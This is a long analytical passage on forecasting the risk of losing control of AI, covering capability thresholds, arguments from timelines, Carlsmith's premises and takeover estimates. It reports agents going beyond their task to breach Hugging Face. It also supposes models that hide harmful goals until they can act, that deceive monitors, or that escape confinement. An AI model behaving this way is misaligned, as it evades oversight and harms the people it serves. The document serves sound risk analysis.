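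Much of the harm in CFG's endings doesn't involve losing control to AI. The hacking in "Plateau" is misuse. In the bad ending of "Big AI", where capable agents still need human oversight, a few companies hold so much power over AI that governments can't challenge them. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought and to let policymakers test their plans, so the endings aren't forecasts, and five bad endings out of ten don't imply a 50% risk.

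Real-world progress hasn't levelled off in late 2026 as it does in "Plateau". That counts against the path but doesn't show which of its endings would have been more likely.

### Capability levels in place of risk estimates

AI companies have to decide what protections a new model needs, even though nobody can tell them the probability that it will cause a disaster. Several have therefore written frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests each new model against that threshold, and commits to certain protections if a model reaches it.

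The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. "Critical" means that a model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model would reach Critical if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

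An ability is much easier to measure than a risk. Testers can give a model a hundred protected computers and count how many it breaks into, and others can repeat the test. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know what the model tends to do when nobody asks it to attack anything, how well the safeguards work, and who will use it. Serious failures may also be too rare to observe. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 runs is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So 3,000 runs without a failure give about 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

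Capability tests can also be inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter protections in its own framework because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through a similar stage with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level.

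Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

The designation is a capability milestone with a date, so anyone who forecast when an OpenAI model would first reach Critical can now score that forecast. It doesn't give the probability that Astra will escape anyone's control, or even that it will do more damage than the previous model. The release limits may well have made the public version less dangerous than a weaker model released without them.

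Suppose a Critical model tries something harmful once in 10,000 uses and its safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, while a High model tries once in 100 uses and its safeguards stop 90%. In a million uses, the Critical model would succeed once and the High model 1,000 times. Even if each of the Critical model's successes did 100 times as much damage, the lower-rated High model would do ten times as much damage in total. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did find that its models were far less prone to compromise infrastructure when running inside ChatGPT's software than outside it, even though their capability rating would be the same in both settings.

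A threshold can also mislead in the other direction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though none of the company's models carried the Critical label. Someone who had treated that label as the point where control becomes doubtful would have been falsely reassured.

Refusing hacking requests and restricting access also mainly protect against outsiders misusing the model. They do much less to stop a model from going beyond its task while the company itself is testing it, as happened in July. Protections during development matter more in that case, and they are harder for people outside the company to check.

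### Thresholds as triggers

A company can answer that a threshold is meant only to trigger action, not to estimate risk. Similarly, officials along a river may order an evacuation when the water reaches a certain mark. The mark doesn't measure the chance of drowning, and the rule would be worse if the officials had to agree on that chance first.

This defence is mostly right. People with very different risk estimates can agree on the same trigger, and a company that sets the trigger in advance will find it harder to justify not acting when a profitable model is ready. Pope and Kokotajlo gave very different risk estimates for AGI by 2030, but both could accept that a model able to break into well-defended systems by itself needs more protection than one that can't.

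Companies need at least a rough estimate of risk to decide where to set a capability threshold and which safeguards are enough once a model crosses it. If a company keeps that estimate private, outsiders can check whether it followed its rule, but not whether the rule was any good.

Some people set their limit in terms of risk. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey that asked national security leaders separately about AGI, loss of control and catastrophe. 61% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above their own limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Such a limit concerns what people care about, but no laboratory test can show when a model crosses it, and two respondents with the same limit can disagree about whether the world is already past it. The survey closed before the breaches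 of 2026.

A company could use both by acting on a capability threshold and publishing the risk it expects with its safeguards in place. For Astra, the company would publish two estimates of how likely a serious control failure is over a stated period, one with the announced limits on access and one without them. The designation would still trigger the safeguards, and outsiders could see how much the company expects them to reduce the risk.

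## Arguments that pass from the date to the danger

People also confuse dates with danger in everyday arguments, usually by leaving out a premise. Each argument in the table moves from a claim about when powerful AI will arrive, or whether it already has, to a claim about danger. The conclusion follows only if the missing premise is true.

| Stated premise | Missing premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
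| Superhuman AI is near. | People will not be able to control it when it comes. | People will soon lose control. |
| Superhuman AI is far off. | People can prepare in the time left, and will. | There is no danger. |
| The predicted date has passed. | The danger was real only if AI arrived by that date. | The warning was wrong. |
| Capable AI is here, and people have kept control of it. | Later systems will resemble today's in the ways that matter for control. | People will keep control. |

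### Vinge's thirty years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterward. These two claims, from the essay's abstract, don't explain why the first should lead to the second.

Vinge gave his reasons later in the essay. He thought that nobody could stop the technology, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them, but Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could plan for five years while less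 than three minutes passed for the jailers, and could eventually give them "helpful advice" that set him free. Vinge expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build the unrestricted version.

None of these reasons depends on Vinge's thirty-year forecast. He based the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and his pessimism about control on the speed of superhuman minds and on human competition. His argument that the prisoner would escape would be just as strong if he had forecast 2093. The hardware trend alone is therefore not a reason to expect a loss of control.

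The premises about control can also be disputed. The jailers might use other fast machines to check the prisoner's advice. Vinge himself called human extinction one possible outcome, and thought people could still influence the conditions under which superhuman intelligence arrives. In the best case he could imagine, humans would enhance their own minds and become their own successors, which would end the human era without any loss of control to machines.

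In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. Such a machine would far surpass every human at all intellectual activities. Because it could design still better machines, Good argued, it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

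Good therefore expected the machine soon but left open whether people would control it. He began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Gizmodo points out that people who quote him almost always leave out both this opening and the condition about control. The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes the opening but ends the famous sentence just before the condition.

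Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently took a position like Good's. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity may lose control of it. He also strongly believes a good future is possible, but probably only if the whole industry changes course.

An argument that people will lose control of AI because it will arrive soon needs separate evidence that safeguards will be inadequate when it arrives, that people will run it anyway, and that it will tend to act against their wishes. A near date supports only the claim about safeguards, and only if people would have used a longer wait to improve them.

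### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, is the best-known source of the opposite argument. In *The case against killer robots*, a Splinter interview that Robohub also carried in February 2015, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In his view, either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but working on it now wouldn't be productive.

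When Ng repeated the comparison in March 2016, he admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that includes the missing premise, that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disputed that premise in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, he argued that when to start working on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading,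 because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and researchers are putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

Superhuman AI could be a serious danger even if it is decades away, because preparing for it could take longer still. Suppose it is 40 years away and preparation takes 50 years, with 30 to find reliable ways to control it and 20 to test them and get every developer to use them. To be ready in time, people would have had to start ten years ago. If they start today, they will finish ten years after the AI arrives, and if they wait until it is only ten years away, they will finish 40 years after it arrives.

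The economist Robin Hanson made the best objection to Russell in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thought it was too early to do much useful work on controlling AI, much as a warning about nuclear weapons would have been too early to act on in 1500. People have usually waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures, so Hanson recommended gathering general resources and waiting to learn more.

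If most of the work can't begin yet, Hanson may be right that starting early is pointless, but that doesn't mean there is no danger. Suppose that, in the example, people can do ten years of the work at any time, but the other 40 require a design that nobody will know until ten years before the AI arrives. If they start today, they finish the general work in year 10, wait until year 30 for the design, and finish everything in year 70. If they start in year 20, they also finish in year 70. Either way, the AI arrives in year 40, 30 years before people can control it.

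Ng's original dates look much less plausible now that many forecasters expect human-level AI within decades or even a few years. But his current position doesn't require a distant date. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 2023 Ng put the chance of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. If AGI had an 80% chance of arriving in that century, and only AGI could cause extinction, his figure would imply a conditional risk of about one in 8 million. Almost all of his confidence would then come from what he expects AI to do after it arrives, rather than from its arrival date.

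A distant date can justify a low risk estimate for a forecast with a deadline, as long as the AI will almost certainly arrive after the deadline and no weaker AI could cause the same harm. Without a deadline, the argument works only if there is enough time left for the necessary preparation and people do it.

### When a predicted date passes

Good also made an earlier forecast that turned out to be wrong. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that machines would bring an explosive development in science in 1978, but added that his expectations might be wrong. The twentieth century ended without the machine he had described in 1965.

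The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI lists I. J. Good's 1965 forecast among failed predictions about AI. Its page, *I. J. Good*, correctly notes that the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but leaves out his condition about control. That condition concerns what would happen once people had such a machine. A missed date is evidence against a timeline but not about this conditional risk, which people can test only if the machine arrives.

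The missed date counts more against Good's hopeful claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, because people have survived for six decades without it. He didn't say how early he meant, though.

Some forecasts are judged wrong before their date has passed. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge* marks his 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years as incorrect because the thirty years ended in 2023. But Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for decades, so he also gave a more specific range, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

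Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI companies could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that there was "zero chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030*, points out that Huang has an enormous financial interest in AI.

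If everyone is still alive in 2031, Huang's prediction will have come true, but this won't show that the risk was zero. A forecaster who put the chance of extinction by then at 10% also put the chance of survival at 90%. Someone who had found 0% and 10% equally credible should now give the 10% view a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47%, which is barely a change from 50%. Survival until 2031 also doesn't show what a more capable system would do in 2035. And if warnings like Coxon's led companies to slow down, the slowdown may be why people survived.

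Repeated, confident misses are much stronger evidence against a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives three unrelated AI milestones a 90% chance each of arriving by a stated date, while another gives each 30%. All three milestones miss their dates. The chance of this was 0.1³, or 0.1%, if the first forecaster's probabilities were right, and 0.7³, or about 34%, if the second's were. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the more cautious one by more than 300 to 1.

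Whether this should also lower trust in the first forecaster's view of the danger depends on how she reached it. If she tends to treat plausible theoretical arguments as near certainties, she may have made the same mistake about both the date and the danger. Her view also deserves less trust if she keeps postponing her dates with the same confidence and never explains what went wrong. But if she bases her view of the danger on experiments that others have repeated, people can judge those experiments for themselves, however inaccurate her dates have been.

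If a date passes without a disaster, that refutes a warning that disaster was nearly certain by then. It is also strong evidence against a warning if the AI arrived on time but the disaster that was supposed to follow quickly didn't happen.

### What control so far can show

In October 2026, Ng said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had revealed "engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He compared AI to aeroplanes, which people can't control perfectly but have learned to control pretty well by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He thinks AI is in the middle of that process.

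A simpler argument is that people have kept control of AI so far, so they will continue to. Russell ridicules an extreme version, that machines can never kill millions of people because they never have. A record without a loss of control is still some evidence, but a short record can't rule out much. If the risk is the same every year, five years without losing control rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 45%. Thirty years would lower this limit to roughly 10%.

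The record may also include near misses. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. In an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that people had taken the success of earlier flights as evidence of safety. On some of those flights, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets, damage that the design didn't allow for. Feynman considered this a warning, and compared it to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

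OpenAI's breach can be read either way. People regained control of the agents, but the agents had already done things that the company's safeguards should have prevented.

Ng's argument is better than the simple one because it relies on engineers fixing what goes wrong. Feynman objected to flying again without understanding the damage, and Ng would presumably object to that too. But learning from failures works only if people can recover from them and later systems are similar enough for the repairs to keep working. Aviation usually meets both conditions. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreck, and airlines can fix the same fault in other aircraft of that type. Yudkowsky and Soares think neither condition would hold for superintelligence.

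Suppose a company has stopped every harmful action by its models for five years because the models write out their reasoning in plain language and staff read it. The company then trains a model whose reasoning nobody can read. The five-year record shows that this safeguard worked on the old models, but staff can't use it on the new one.

More capable models may also have different reasons to behave well. A model with harmful goals might follow instructions as long as it had no chance of getting away with anything else. Its record would then look the same as that of a model without those goals. If a later model had the same goals and could get away with acting on them, years of good behaviour by the weaker model would be poor evidence that the later one would behave well.

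Past control is a good reason to expect future control if the record is long enough for the level of risk in question and the systems, their safeguards and their uses stay much the same. A company that ran one model in the same job for ten years without trouble could reasonably expect the eleventh year to be similar. But AI companies replace their models every few months and often give the new ones more to do.

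## Forecasts that estimate control separately

When a new AI system differs from those people have controlled so far, forecasters can't rely on that record to estimate whether people will control it. Several researchers have estimated control or safeguards separately, so that evidence about when AI capabilities will arrive can change one part of a forecast without changing the rest.

### Carlsmith's six premises

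In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

His argument has six premises, which must all come true by 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise after the first assuming that the earlier ones are true.

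1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
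6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities in Carlsmith's report gives about 5%. The product of the first five, 5.4%, is the report's closest equivalent to a forecast of losing control. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not give new values for the six probabilities.

Only the first premise is a capability timeline, and Carlsmith invites readers to replace his 65% with their own figure. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and who keeps his other answers, gets a total of 7.9%. The second premise also looks more likely than it did in 2021, since AI companies have since built agents that plan and act by themselves. Treating both premises as certain raises the total to 9.9%. New evidence about feasibility and incentives can therefore at most roughly double Carlsmith's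 original estimate, unless it also changes his answers about control.

Shorter timelines might well change Carlsmith's conditional probabilities. He noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, so a reader who expects APS systems by 2030 should probably raise the third probability.

Carlsmith saw several chances for people to keep control. Developers may find it fairly easy to remove a system's tendency to seek power, or they may see failures in weaker systems and decide not to deploy the dangerous ones. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, governments and companies may contain the problem. He expected serious failures to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, though he thought these responses would work less well if AI sped up its own development.

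He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Low and high values for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made a final round of updates in May 2023. In each row of the table, the last two columns show the product of each group's answers up to and including that row.

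| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Product, Carlsmith | Product, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

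The superforecasters' overall estimate for existential catastrophe by 2070 was 1%, against Carlsmith's original 5%. These totals don't show that the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to powerful AI arriving by 2070 and to alignment being difficult, and a similar probability to a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed mostly about what would happen after that. Carlsmith thought damage on that scale would have a 40% chance of leading to permanent disempowerment, and the superforecasters thought 5%. The last premise accounts for most of the remaining gap, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of philosophy or ethics. Someone who expects the AI systems that replace people to create a good future can accept the first five premises and reject the sixth. That would lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe without making her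 more confident that people will keep control.

### Why the product is 0.2% and not 1%

Carlsmith reported that the product of the superforecasters' answers didn't match their overall estimate, but he didn't explain why. Part of the mismatch may come from using medians, which can mislead when multiplied or divided.

Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. One answers 5% and 90%, another answers 90% and 5%, and the third answers 10% and 10%. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 4.5%, 4.5% and 1%, with a median of 4.5%. But the median answer for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

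The choice between the two totals changes the estimated chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 about fivefold. The product gives about 0.5%, while dividing the overall 1% by the 40% for the last premise gives 2.5%. Both calculations combine medians, so neither figure is reliable.

Good Judgment also asked some questions outside the chain. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. Assuming that it did, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, which leaves out any AGI that arrives after 2070. That is still more than twice their 1% estimate for 2070, so they apparently expected much of the danger to come later.

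The 40% for AGI is also half their 80% for APS systems by the same year. The two answers can be consistent because an APS system has to excel only at some tasks, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

The review changed Carlsmith's view only somewhat. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. But he conceded that lower numbers should make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more confident.

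### Whether a long chain lowers the answer

Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low and partly blamed the number of premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, which gives a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The 85% was his probability that APS systems would be feasible by then, so about 15 of the remaining 23 percentage points came from the chance that they wouldn't be. He told Carlsmith that he would give people much better odds of survival if AGI came after 2070.

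Soares's objection to long chains of premises, known as the multi-stage fallacy, has two parts. People hesitate to give answers close to 0% or 100%, so every extra premise tends to pull the combined probability down. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 12.5% from three premises and 1.6% from six. People also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument, for example, companies have already deployed dangerous systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who took that seriously might conclude that the world handles AI badly and raise her next answer.

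Soares recommended also writing the argument the other way round, as a list of things that must all go right for people to survive. A habit of answering 50% for each item then raises the estimated chance of catastrophe instead of lowering it. With three conditions, it gives a 12.5% chance of survival and an 87.5% chance of catastrophe.

Carlsmith had discussed this bias in his report. He tried versions with fewer premises and with positive wording, and kept his answers consistent across them. He admitted, though, that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He argued that a short argument, or a single direct estimate, can hide how many separate things have to happen. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

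In his replies to Soares, he said that even the simplest version of the worry contains about three separate claims: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. He also objected that a chain of conditions for survival works only if people need every condition in it. A chain might include a highly competent research community, for instance, but people could survive without one if alignment turned out to be easy.

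Carlsmith is right that using many premises isn't itself a mistake, since some outcomes do require many things to happen. But Soares identified a real source of bias, and Carlsmith's rewritten versions are a weak test for it because the same person supplied the probabilities. Taking medians could by itself produce the gap between the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1%, so the gap isn't clear evidence for Soares. Comparing the product of each forecaster's premise probabilities with that forecaster's direct estimate would be more informative. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether these two numbers differed, and in which direction.

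### Risk with and without safeguards

In a shorter design, forecasters estimate a risk, then estimate it again assuming that AI has some capability, and again assuming that safeguards are also in place. The Forecasting Research Institute used this design for biological risk in 2025, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

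The median expert's answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It then fell to 0.4% on the further assumption that companies and governments had adopted a set of safeguards:

- AI companies don't release the weights of their leading models, which would let anyone run and alter them.
- The companies also guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions.
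- The law requires firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

On these figures, safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the capability adds. A complete forecast also needs the probability that anyone would adopt the safeguards, which the institute didn't combine with these figures. For example, with a 30% chance of adoption, the risk given the capability would be 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.25%, or about 1%.

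The experts also considered a milestone that is easier to check, which was an AI model matching the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. They put the risk at 1.5% if this happened. Most participants expected it to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The timeline was therefore wrong by at least five years, but that doesn't make the conditional estimate wrong. The baseline needs to change, though, because it included the possibility that AI wouldn't reach the milestone. If an expert gave a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the milestone, then to be consistent she can't have thought the milestone more than 20% likely. Once she learned that a model had reached it, her answers implied a risk closer to 1.5%.

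### Test scores and laboratory work

A later survey casts doubt on whether forecasters update that way. After August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median probability for a similar but slightly broader event in 2028, which also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, was still 0.3%. These were different people, and some may have expected better safeguards, but the figure is far below what the first group's conditional answers would suggest.

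The same people predicted the results of a randomized trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025, including some models without their biological safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. The results were 6.6% for the internet-only group and 5.2% for the AI group, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish.

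Matching experts on a written test was therefore a poor guide to how much those models would help a beginner in a laboratory. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median risk estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Although they had been badly wrong about the capability, 30 didn't change their risk estimates and nine raised them. The group put the risk at 0.7% if AI increased the success rate fivefold in a future trial.

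This risk comes mostly from people misusing AI or making mistakes with it, so the percentages don't measure the chance of AI escaping control. Many of the safeguards also work differently. A DNA company can check its customers without relying on the AI model to behave well, but using one AI to monitor another can fail if the monitored AI deceives the monitor.

A survey about loss of control could still use the same order of questions, asking first for the risk in 2028, then for the risk if a company has an Automated Coder by 2027, and then for the risk if the company also runs it in isolated workspaces with people reading its logs. Forecasters would have to say how much they expect those precautions to help. The laboratory trial also suggests that a milestone close to the feared event, such as an agent staying hidden on a real network, would be a better choice than a high score on a computer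 security exam.

### A mitigation scenario without a milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel survey varied the pace of AI progress without specifying safeguards. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey that instead varied the response to AI risks, without fixing how capable AI becomes. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in two scenarios. Organisations and governments keep their existing practices under "business as usual" and make cost-effective efforts to address the risks under "pragmatic mitigations".

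Under business as usual, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Those percentages are high partly because MIT defines catastrophic broadly, as a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or harms that are hard to count, such as the collapse of democratic norms. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so it would qualify. His fourth premise requires damage equal to six Katrinas, and his fifth requires far more. A minority of very high answers may also have raised the means.

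The 24 risks can't be added up, because they may overlap. The same attack on a power grid could count under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "AI security vulnerabilities". Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, but with overlap the chance could be much lower.

The experts rated "dangerous capabilities" among the most severe harms, and it was one of the five that stayed above 10% after mitigation. To rate the harm from a capability, an expert has to imagine that AI gains the ability, that somebody misuses it or the system acts on it, and that the safeguards fail, so a single rating combines judgments about capability and control. One participant whom MIT quotes describes such capabilities as hard to predict and control, and also warns of "catastrophic misuse", which is a different problem from losing control.

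The experts in the biological study expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk, while MIT's experts expected less from theirs. The two studies cover different dangers, but differences in wording probably explain some of the gap too. A forecaster can picture a law that makes DNA companies screen orders, but "pragmatic" efforts could mean almost anything, and she may assume they are cheap and weak.

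### Asking whether control will come first

The Metaculus question on whether people will solve the control problem before weak AGI is even more directly about control. Its latest available median is 1%, as reported earlier. The answer is no if weak AGI arrives first, while a yes requires someone to judge that the problem has been solved, for which there is no accepted test.

In a 2026 Metaculus forecast, the median date for weak AGI was 23 June 2028, about two years away. The forecasters' median probability that the control problem would be solved first was 1%. In the earlier two-clock model, these figures imply a median wait of about 198 years for a solution. Using the forecasters' mean probability of 4.5% instead shortens the wait to about 42 years.

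Few people who work on the control problem would defend the 198-year figure. Some forecasters probably doubt that anyone would declare the problem solved within two years, even if safeguards were working well. Others may think it has no complete solution. The 1% figure is therefore poor evidence about whether people will have adequate control of the first weak AGI.

### Why adequate control is hard to forecast

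Forecasters lack an agreed measure of control. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sets out research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research, and notes that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple choices in test design. Two forecasters could disagree about whether a company had adequate control in 2028 if one looked at its monitoring tests and the other at its record of breaches.

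The number of reported breaches depends on how hard companies look for them, so it is a less objective measure than it seems. Anthropic found its three only because it reviewed its old test records. A company that never checked would report none. A forecast that reported breaches will fall next year could therefore prove right because safeguards improved or because companies searched less.

Successful control is also hard to observe. When a safeguard stops an attempted escape, staff may see an alert. But if nothing happens all year, the safeguards may have deterred the model, the model may never have had any tendency to escape, or it may be waiting for a better chance. Carlsmith suggests that other AI failures could provide that chance by throwing society into disorder.

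A published forecast can also change what it predicts. Carlsmith remarks that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021 than did. Warnings may have helped limit their spread, and warnings about AI could likewise make losing control less likely. Capability forecasts also influence people, for example by attracting investors, but forecasts of losing control are aimed directly at the people who can prevent it.

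A forecaster can sometimes account for the effect of her own forecast on the risk. Suppose the risk is 40% if she publishes nothing, and each percentage point in her published forecast prompts enough safety work to reduce the risk by 0.6 points. If she publishes 40%, the risk falls to 16% and her forecast is wrong. If she publishes 25%, the risk falls by 15 points to 25%, which matches her forecast.

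Sometimes no single forecast can be accurate, because publishing it changes the risk. Suppose governments will act only on a forecast of 20% or more, and the risk is 5% if they act and 30% if they don't. A forecast of 30% would make them act, lowering the risk to 5%, while a forecast of 5% would leave the risk at 30%. The forecaster can instead publish two conditional forecasts, 30% without government action and 5% with it, which can both be correct whatever governments do.

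## The takeover estimates of autumn 2026

In November 2026, Paul Christiano estimated the risk of an AI takeover over the next year and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He had given lower numbers in September, and the evidence he cites for raising them is mostly about the pace of AI progress. His estimates are therefore useful for checking how much a shorter timeline should change a risk forecast.

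Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent training on human feedback, a method used to build modern chatbots. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He gave the November estimates in a personal capacity.

### What he said and on what condition

In his *personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also warned about building superintelligence without more robust alignment, but attached no date to that warning.

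Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. In the first, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't require deaths, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He gave more numbers on 16 November in a podcast interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

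| Date | Event | His estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Loss of control within one year | 4% | None ("all-things-considered") |
| September | Loss of control within three years | 15% | None ("all-things-considered") |
| 9 November | Takeover within three years | "high risk" | Allows for realistic policy responses |
| 9 November | Takeover, no deadline stated | "something like a coin flip" | People build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
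| 16 November | Takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated, but seems to allow for some slowing |
| 16 November | Takeover within one year | "significantly more than a 10% risk" | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Development continues on its current path without slowing |

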